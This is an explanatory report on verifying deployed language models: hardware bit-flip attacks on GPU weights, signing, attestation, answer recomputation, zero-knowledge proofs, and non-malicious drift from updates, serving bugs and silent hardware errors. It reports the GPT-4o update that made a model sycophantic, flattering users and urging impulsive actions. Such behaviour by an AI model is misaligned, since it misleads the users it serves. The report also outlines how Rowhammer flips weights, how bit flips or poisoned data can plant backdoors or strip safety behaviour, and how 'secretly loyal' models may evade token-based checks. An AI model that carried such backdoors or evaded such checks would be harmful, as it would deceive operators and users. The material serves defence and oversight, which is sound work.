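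Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make Rowhammer work on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, in *GPUHammer*. The card's memory chips have a defence that detects heavily used rows and recharges their neighbours, but it can track only a limited number of rows. The researchers overloaded it by also reading decoy rows, and flipped a total of eight bits across the four memory banks they attacked.

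The attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one GPU. The attacker first finds a vulnerable spot in their own memory, then releases that memory so that the victim's weights end up there, and finally hammers the neighboring rows.

Single bit flips in the weights of five well-known image classifiers reduced their accuracy by between 56% and 80%, while the hash of each model's file on disk stayed correct. The weights were in FP16, a 16-bit format, and each flip changed the top bit of a weight's exponent. This multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.5 becomes 32,768.

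The operator would soon notice this sabotage. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) also lists earlier experiments in which bit flips planted a backdoor or removed a language model's safety behaviour.

NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores an extra byte of check data for every 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. The 2025 experiment assumed that ECC was off, which some cloud customers choose because ECC reduces speed and available memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to read the target's neighbours much more often than the decoys. On four types of card with ECC off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for the original attack. The flips included 387 groups with two flipped bits, which ECC can detect, and two groups with three,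 which ECC may "repair" to the wrong value without warning.

With ECC on, an A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour. The card is supposed to stop when this happens, but it took about 10 milliseconds to do so, and in that time a program could still use the corrupted data. The researchers exploited this to gain full control of the computer. They tested only workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The leading data-centre GPUs use a different type, HBM, so the results don't show that those are equally vulnerable. An operator that doesn't share its GPUs with strangers also faces much less risk. (Memory faults without an attacker are a matter for the next section.)

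### Hash manifests

A model usually comes as many files, including several pieces of the weights, the settings, and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. The publisher's software computes the SHA-256 hash of every file and lists the hashes next to the file names in a hash manifest. The user's software later makes its own list from the files it has and compares the two, which reveals any file that someone has changed, removed or added.

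A match proves that the files on the disk are the ones on the list, but the user still has to trust whoever supplied the list. Hugging Face shows a hash for each large file, including files that an attacker has uploaded. The insurer should therefore record the hashes on the day it approves the model and keep them somewhere the serving staff can't change them.

Hashing a model's files takes very little time. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes 2 gigabytes per second can process in 70 seconds. Since someone could alter the files after the download, it makes sense to repeat the check whenever the model is loaded. The check can't detect a bit that flips in memory after loading.

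### Model signing

A signature on the manifest shows who approved it. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that develops security tools, released version 1.0 of a model-signing library. The library hashes all the files in a model's folder, signs the resulting manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format.

Publishers can sign with a key of their own, but they then have to keep it secret for years. Sigstore, a free public service that the library supports, avoids the need for a permanent key:

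1. The publisher's computer generates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to this account and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The computer signs the manifest and deletes the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, in which anyone can look for signatures made in their name.
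5. The user's software checks the signature, the certificate, the log entry and the identity of the signer.

Users have to specify in advance whose signature they will accept. The people behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed their malware with their own account, and the valid signature would have failed only a check for OpenAI's identity. Users must also trust both Sigstore and the company that runs the login, as well as everyone at the publisher who can use the account.

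NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025, but signed models are still the exception on public hubs. Signing adds perhaps a few seconds to the time hashing takes, so speed isn't the main obstacle. One reason may be that users rarely check signatures, so publishers gain little by signing.

Without waiting for publishers, the insurer can put the weights, loading code and system prompt in one folder, have its own reviewers sign the whole folder, and configure its servers to reject anything else. If it uses a model through a developer's service, the developer would have to do this.

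### Build provenance

A signature shows who released a file but not how they made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, is a set of requirements for recording this. Build level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate its jobs, so that the engineers who start a job can't forge its record.

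If a developer applies this to training, the service hashes the training code, settings and datasets, runs the job, and hashes the resulting weights. Then it signs a statement that it produced these weights from these inputs. Later steps, such as quantisation, can have their own signed statements. Quantising the weights produces a file with a different hash, but a statement can link the new hash to the old one. The insurer can then trace the 4-bit file on its server back to the checkpoint that the developer tested.

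The record is only as reliable as the service that made it. If a small model is trained on a cloud company's machines, that service is independent of the developer. But the largest developers control their own training systems, so a chief executive who wants to hide a change may have power over the people who maintain the record. An outsider can't easily check the record by repeating the training, which would cost as much as the original and might not produce exactly the same weights.

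Creating and signing the records takes few resources compared with training, but moving a research team's improvised scripts into a locked-down build service can take a lot of work. GitHub and the main package registries for JavaScript and Python already support signed build records for ordinary software, but few model publishers provide them for training.

### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials for an AI system lists its components. It might name the base model, the datasets, any later fine-tuning, and the software libraries and their versions, with a hash for each. Two common formats for software bills of materials have added fields for AI systems, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024.

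To produce such a list, a tool collects what it can from the model's files and documentation, and the developer fills in the rest and signs the result. The signature proves only that the developer made these statements. If the developer leaves out a dataset, by accident or on purpose, nothing in the list shows that it is missing, so the reader has to trust that the list is complete.

The list is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers discover that a public dataset has been poisoned, an insurer with ten models can search its ten lists for that dataset instead of writing to ten suppliers. Running the tool costs almost nothing, but finding out what went into an old dataset can take weeks of staff time. Companies such as Red Hat include software bills of materials in their supply-chain protection. But developers of commercial models often treat their training data as a trade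 secret, so the most important entries are the most likely to be missing.

### Attestation in trusted hardware

All the proofs so far concern files. An insurer that uses a hosted model never sees the files, and the company running the model could sign one set and load another. Attestation addresses this by having a chip report what the server has loaded.

The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into it. When the server starts, the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it, and each piece then hashes the next. The last of these is the serving program, which can hash the weights and the system prompt. The chip keeps a running value *m*, called the measurement, and updates it with each new item *x*:

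*m′ = H(m ‖ H(x))*

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to the measurement but can't set it to a chosen value, so a server that has loaded the wrong weights can't later produce the measurement for the right ones.

The customer's software sends the server a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, *m*, and the public key that the server uses for encrypted connections. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares *m* with the expected value. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report, and the public key ensures that the report comes from the machine the customer is connected to.

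This proves that a genuine chip started with particular software and, if the serving program measures them, particular weights and a particular prompt. Someone the insurer trusts must have calculated the expected value from the approved files. The developer can show those files to an auditor while keeping them secret from customers. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the approved software or bits that flip after loading.

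Customers also have to trust the manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the server. TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, used a device built for under $1,000 to read the signals between a server's processor and its memory. It extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel chips, which would let an attacker forge reports. Since the company that runs a model usually has physical access to the servers, or hires someone who does, attestation is more reliable against a remote intruder or a careless administrator than against a determined provider.

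In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that this feature slowed most typical language-model requests on NVIDIA's H100 by less than 7%, and caused almost no slowdown for the largest model they tested. Several cloud companies rent out GPUs with this feature. Apple has used attestation since 2024 for the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. The devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Language-model providers don't usually offer customers a measurement that covers the weights and system prompt. Ristea and Mavroudis propose attestation as one of two ways to establish what a model name refers to, but it only works if the provider cooperates.

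### Recomputing a sample of answers

Another approach is to check the answers instead of the machine. Someone with the approved weights can rerun a customer's prompt and see whether the result is consistent with the answer the customer received. Different hardware gives slightly different numbers for the same model, so the check has to tolerate small differences without accepting a different model.

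TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, compares activations. While the provider's software generates an answer, it records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, and their positions, for every 32 tokens. It compresses these into 258 bytes and sends them with the answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full activations would take 32 tokens × 4,096 values × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the approved model and checks whether the same positions have nearly the same values. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. In the published tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

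DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) can check a model from its output text alone. Tokens are normally picked at random, so the same prompt can have many legitimate answers. But if the provider and verifier agree on the random numbers in advance, the verifier can predict nearly every token an honest provider would produce. If the actual tokens differ from these predictions by more than numerical noise can explain, that is evidence of a change. After 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999), with no extra computation for the provider.

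Both methods show that the approved weights and prompt could have produced the checked answers, but they give no direct evidence about the unchecked ones. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a random check of 300 answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one from the cheaper model. If it does so for one request in a million, the chance is about 0.03%. The provider must also not know which answers will be checked until it has sent them.

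A subtle change might go undetected even when the relevant answers are checked. In ordinary conversations, the secretly loyal models that Lamerton and Roger trained had almost the same next-token probabilities as the originals, so a test that uses only tokens would have little to detect. It is unclear whether their activations would differ enough for TOPLOC to detect the change.

Someone also has to hold the approved weights. With an open model, this can be the insurer or a company it trusts and pays to do so. With a closed model, it would have to be the developer or an auditor with access. Checking 1% of the answers adds less than 1% to the computation, so this is one of the less compute-intensive ways to verify a running service. Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in 2025 to check work from strangers' computers while training its model INTELLECT-2. DiFR comes with free software for vLLM, a widely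 used serving program, but commercial services have not generally adopted either method.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

In principle, a provider can prove that an answer came from particular weights without showing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to the approved weights, a short string that, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider's software converts the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy those equations. The customer's software can check the proof quickly, even though the calculation was long.

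This is the strongest proof of the seven. It covers the whole calculation, so an answer would fail if it came from a different model or from one with a flipped weight. The customer doesn't need to trust the provider, the chip or anyone with access to the server. They still have to trust the cryptography, the software that implements it, and whoever confirmed that the commitment belongs to the approved model. If the system prompt is secret too, the proof needs a second commitment for it. The proof doesn't cover anything outside the model, such as a program that edits the answer before the customer sees it.

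The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built a system called zkLLM that could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A modern GPU does the same pass without a proof in less than a second, so the proof takes at least 900 times as long. That delay might be acceptable for a few important decisions a day, but not for a chat service. Systems like this also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so they prove the output of a close approximation of the model. Adoption is mostly limited to research and blockchain projects.

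### Which proof stops which attack?

An operator can combine these methods. A signature connects a file to its publisher, provenance connects the file to its training data, attestation connects the file to a server, and recomputation or a zero-knowledge proof connects the server to an answer.

Suppose Hartwell Repairs has placed 250 poisoned pages in the developer's training data, and the model recommends the firm whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer hashes and signs the weights. The build record and the bill of materials both correctly list the hash of the poisoned dataset. The server's chip reports that it has loaded exactly these weights. When a customer uses the phrase, the assistant recommends Hartwell. A verifier recomputes the answer and gets the same recommendation, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the computation with near certainty. All these checks correctly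 pass, because the approved model is the one that runs.

The table shows which methods would reveal each attack if the signed manifest covers the weights and loading code but not the prompt, and if the chip measures all three.

| Attack | Signed manifest | Provenance and bill of materials | Attestation | Recomputed sample | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the weights file | Yes | Yes, the hash doesn't match | Yes | Usually | Yes |
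| Someone adds malware to the loading code | Yes | Only if they list the code | Yes | No, the answers stay the same | No |
| An impostor publishes a look-alike model | Yes, if the user checks who signed | Yes, if the user checks who signed | Yes | Yes, if its answers differ | Yes |
| One employee rewrites the system prompt | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the verifier uses the approved prompt | Yes, if it covers the prompt |
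| A bit flips in GPU memory | No | No | No | Only if it affects a checked answer | Yes |
| An outsider poisons the training data | No | No, but they help to trace the source | No | No | No |

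## Why does behaviour change when nobody has attacked the system?

The insurer's assistant answers 97 of every 100 customers correctly in January, but only 90 in March. The service still has the same name, and the security team finds no sign of an intruder. Five ordinary problems can cause such a drop, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | What has changed | Does the hash of the weights change? | Typical repair |
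|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Customers' questions, or the right answers to them | No | New documents or retraining |
| Retraining or an update | The weights | Yes | Return to the previous version |
| New prompt or setting | Another part of the configuration | No | Restore the old prompt or setting |
| Serving bug | The software that runs the model | No | Fix or withdraw the software |
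| Silent hardware error | The results of some calculations | Not if the model is already in service | Remove the faulty chip |

Behavioural drift is a change over time in what a system does while its public name stays the same. It is caused by updates, new settings, bugs and hardware errors. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system receives, so an assistant given the same questions it got in January would still answer them as it did then.

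### Distribution shift

Developers train and test a model on data from a particular period and mix of people. Distribution shift is a later change in the inputs or in the world that makes the model less accurate, even though the model itself has not changed.

Suppose the assistant gets 97% of ordinary questions right, but 80% of questions about flood damage. If *s* is the share of flood questions, its overall accuracy is *97(1 − s) + 80s*. In a normal month, 2% of questions are about floods, so overall accuracy is 96.7%. After a river floods, the share rises to 40% and overall accuracy falls to 90.2%, although accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The insurer wouldn't see the drop by rerunning January's test, because that test still contains January's mix of questions, but it could explain the drop by scoring each topic separately.

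The other main form is concept drift, in which the right answers change while the questions stay the same, as when the deductible rises to $750. Rerunning the old test would again give a good score, this time because the answer key is out of date too. If the assistant looks up the deductible in the customer's policy, the insurer can fix the problem by replacing the document. If the outdated information is in the model's weights, such as what a new roof usually costs, the developer may have to retrain the model.

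### Retraining and updates

Retraining can make a model worse at something the developer wasn't trying to change, because the same weights contribute to many different answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

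OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update probably made a model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

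Adding a useful signal to training can change behaviour without an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank answer. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and user ratings 0.4, the frank answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours the flattering answer.

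OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

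Nobody had altered a file without authority, so GPT-4o kept its data integrity. But the update made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. GPT-4o therefore lost its system integrity, even though the right people had approved every step.

People easily misread such changes, as an earlier dispute over GPT-4 shows. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the model's March and June versions. In the first version of their paper, they reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

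Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper confused what a model does on a given prompt (its behaviour) with what it is able to do (its capability). All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so the scores reflected a change of habit and were little evidence of mathematical skill. The June version also wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the test counted as a failure even when the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, the measured fall was smaller, from 84% to 51%.

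The critics were right that the first results did not show a loss of ability, but a change in behaviour alone can break a customer's product. If the insurer's software had passed GPT-4's code straight to another program, the new formatting marks would have stopped the code from running, however good it was.

### Prompts and settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, lets a model read files, edit code and run commands. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic's API, through which customers call the same models directly, was unaffected.

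The first change was to the effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, this made the model slightly less capable but much faster. Anthropic told users about the change and let them choose a higher level, but most kept the default. After more complaints, it reversed the decision on 7 April.

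On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to reduce the processing needed to resume old conversations. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to reprocess everything at each turn. After an hour without activity, the cache was probably gone, so the engineers decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back.

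A bug made the software delete Claude's record of its earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. With less and less of that record available, Claude repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also meant that the cached copy no longer matched the conversation, which required extra processing. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

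On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

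Anthropic's report gives no margin of error for the 3%. When a company runs many evaluations, one may show a small drop by chance, so this result alone is modest evidence that the instruction was harmful. Reversing the change was still sensible, because shorter answers did not justify much risk to code quality.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an outside analysis of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although the company did not confirm all her claims. InfoQ also quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling customers. A benchmark score applies to the configuration tested, so the objection is fair even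 if the weights stayed the same.

### Serving bugs

A change in the serving software can affect answers even if the weights, prompt and settings stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic ran its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and the faults affected different models on different machines.

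The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for conversations of up to a million tokens, and users received worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread work between servers sent more short requests to these servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected.

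The harm was uneven, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout across all platforms on 18 September.

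The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault involved the step that chooses the next token. Anthropic's software keeps only the most probable tokens, typically until their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, and then chooses among them at random. To do this, it sorts tokens by probability across several chips. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared during this process. Some operations used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) had switched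 others to 32-bit numbers, so different operations could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. It affected Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

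Losing one token can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the insurer's assistant has written "Your deductible is $" and gives "500" a probability of 95%, "250" 3% and "1,000" 2%. If "500" disappears, only the two wrong answers remain, and the assistant will pick $250 about 60% of the time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Neither signed weights nor attestation would have revealed these faults, since Anthropic had released the faulty changes itself.

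Complaints about a model getting worse don't always lead to such a clear cause. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison remarked that they often turn out to be unfounded, and considered Anthropic's fault, which degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, notable because it was real. When users complained that autumn about OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large fault. The team blamed a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

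### Why the evaluations missed these faults

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try them by hand, and releases them to a small group first. In both 2025 and 2026, users still noticed the problems before the company explained them.

An average can hide a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose the assistant is right 97% of the time on a correct server and 80% of the time on a wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. If 16% do, it falls by 2.7 points. In either case, a customer whose requests keep going to the wrong server gets wrong answers 20% of the time instead of 3%.

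Claude's ability to recover from mistakes also hid the faults of 2025. If a bug inserts a wrong token into a program, the model may correct it a few lines later. A test that checks only the final result then still passes, even though the user may have had a slower and more irritating session.

Other faults appeared only in circumstances that the tests didn't reproduce. The caching bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour, whereas a typical automated test starts a new session and finishes it without a break. Some Anthropic staff also used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce internally. The faulty change passed several human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic later gave its code-review tool the change and the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

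In 2025, overlapping faults at Anthropic caused symptoms that differed by model, platform and date, so they looked like random variation. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the symptoms occurred. Anthropic did not immediately connect a rise in complaints on 29 August with the routine server change it had made that day.

Finally, an evaluation can only find what it measures. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o release covered many other qualities, but not sycophancy. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to its system prompt. These measures address the known gaps, though a fault of a new kind could still get through. (Release gates are part of the worked specification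 later on.)

### Hardware errors that raise no alarm

Chips can also give wrong results without any bug in the software. In silent data corruption, hardware miscalculates or corrupts stored data without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory doesn't check whether a processor multiplied two numbers correctly.

Such errors are extremely rare on one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips for months. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, an average of one every nine days.

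The most detailed figures come from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report monitoring its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (equivalent to 10,000 GPUs running for 3,500 hours each). They confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would average one about every eight days.

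The rates are similar but measure different things. Meta counted interruptions, whereas only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. If Meta's hardware behaved the same way, Meta had many more errors than it noticed. ByteDance's count is probably a little low too, since other checks found one more faulty GPU, and some errors may have escaped every check.

Ma and colleagues studied how such errors affect a model by pairing each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same training, so any difference came from the fault. At a single training step, the worst error in the gradient was about 5% of the gradient's size. During pre-training, the loss stayed similar, but the weights gradually moved away from those on the healthy machine. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines performed about as well as the healthy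 versions, but on some machines the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the weights completely.

A developer may therefore finish training with somewhat different weights and never know. The developer then hashes and signs them as usual, so the file has data integrity even if the model doesn't meet its specification.

Testing the chips in advance helps less than one might expect. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Some chips failed only on particular operations with particular numbers. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times, and only one run went wrong. The manufacturer's tests, which took hours, identified just two of eight faulty machines. (All eight had already passed an earlier screening, so they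 were unusually hard cases.)

Chips also wear out. In Zheng and colleagues' study, only 25% of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards, so a test on delivery would have found nothing wrong with most of these chips.

The alternative is to check calculations while training runs. Most of the work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and there is an old shortcut for checking the result. If *C = AB*, then adding up each row of *C* must give the same totals as multiplying *A* by the row totals of *B*:

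*(AB)1 = A(B1)*

Here *1* is a column of ones. Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row totals of *B* are 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these gives the same results, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip had produced 30 instead of 22, the first row of the product would have added up to 49, which does not match 41. For large matrices, calculating the totals takes much less work than repeating the multiplication.

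Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even when the chip has no fault. ByteDance's system, Aegis, therefore calculates the totals with more precise numbers. If they look suspicious, it repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Training software already calculates some results twice to save memory, and Aegis compares those results too. ByteDance checked only a sample of the multiplications, which kept the slowdown to 0.86%.

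Other methods look for the effects of a fault. Meta (2025) reports that a tool that monitors ordinary computing work for anomalies outperformed test-based methods by 41%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) deliberately introduces faults into training and proposes a lightweight check for harmful changes to the weights. Such a check is most likely to catch errors that produce a jump in the loss or an invalid number, and could miss the small deviations that Ma and colleagues observed.

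### Why the same question can get a different answer

Repeating a calculation exposes a faulty chip only if healthy chips always give the same result. ByteDance made its training deterministic, so that the same inputs gave exactly the same bits. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01%. Debugging took 70% less time, because engineers no longer had to wonder whether a small difference was normal.

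Most services that run language models can give users different answers to identical requests, a property called nondeterminism. Some of this variation is intentional and is controlled by a setting called temperature, which determines how randomly the software picks tokens. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, identical requests can get different answers.

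The underlying reason is that computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A real chip keeps more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, so small rounding differences can still add up.

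The same request can get a different answer depending on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between customers. A server processes requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The software splits up its additions differently for large and small batches, which can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that this is the main cause of the variation. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

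To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long and all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". That phrase then became part of the context for the rest of the answer, so the answers could drift further apart.

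The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary one. Further work might reduce this slowdown, since Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the code. Identical answers are guaranteed only for one combination of hardware and software, so a new type of GPU may give slightly different results.

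### Can a system that picks words at random be predictable?

About a sixth of 6,000 rolls of a fair die will be sixes, even though nobody can predict the next roll. An assistant that chooses its words at random can be predictable in the same way. If it answers 97% of a fixed kind of question correctly, and its errors are independent, it should get between about 959 and 981 answers right in 95 out of 100 tests of 1,000 questions each. A score of 930 would give the insurer strong evidence that something had changed.

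The insurer can also let the wording vary while requiring some things to stay the same, and its specification should fix the figures a customer is given. "Your deductible is $500" and "You would pay the first $500 yourself" are different sequences of tokens with different hashes, but both give the right figure. Writing such a specification is harder when the model acts as well as talks. If one different word leads a programming assistant to open a different file, its next ten actions may differ too, and the insurer would have to set limits on the assistant's actions along the way as well as on the result.

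Exact repetition is still useful when a customer disputes an answer. To reproduce the answer, the insurer would need the full input (including any retrieved documents), the settings, the software version and the starting number for the random choices. It would also need serving software that gives the same result regardless of load. Without these, the insurer can run the question 1,000 times and estimate how often the assistant gives the disputed answer, but it can't show why this customer received it.

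## How can a user tell that a hosted model has changed?

The insurer approved its assistant in January and wants to know in March whether the same system is still answering customers. If it ran the model on its own servers, it could compare hashes. With a hosted model, it sees only a name, the answers and perhaps some metadata, and has to work out from these whether anything behind the name has changed.

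### Referential stability

Names in ordinary software usually keep referring to the same thing. If a researcher reports a flaw in version 1.4.2 of a program, anyone can check whether they have that version. Ristea and Mavroudis call this property referential stability. In their notation, an identifier *i*, such as a model name, refers to a configuration *r(i; c)* in circumstances *c*. The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C*, such as a year or a country, if *r(i; c)* is the same for every *c* in *C*.

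A safety claim stays useful only if the model's name still refers to the configuration that the auditor tested. Suppose an auditor reports in January that the assistant favours no repair firm, and in March a researcher finds it recommending Hartwell. If the configuration is the same, either the audit was wrong or the two used different methods. If it has changed, the audit may have been right about a system that no longer exists, and nobody can check. The same doubt arises when an auditor tests a model before its release, or when several companies host one open model under the same name.

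### OpenAI's fingerprints

OpenAI's older programming interface used to offer a partial check by returning a short code, called *system_fingerprint*, with each response. OpenAI said in its documentation that the code identified the backend configuration that served the request, and it advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt from one account in batches of 100, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed (the starting number for random choices). They collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names were dated snapshots, which OpenAI presents as fixed versions.

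| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
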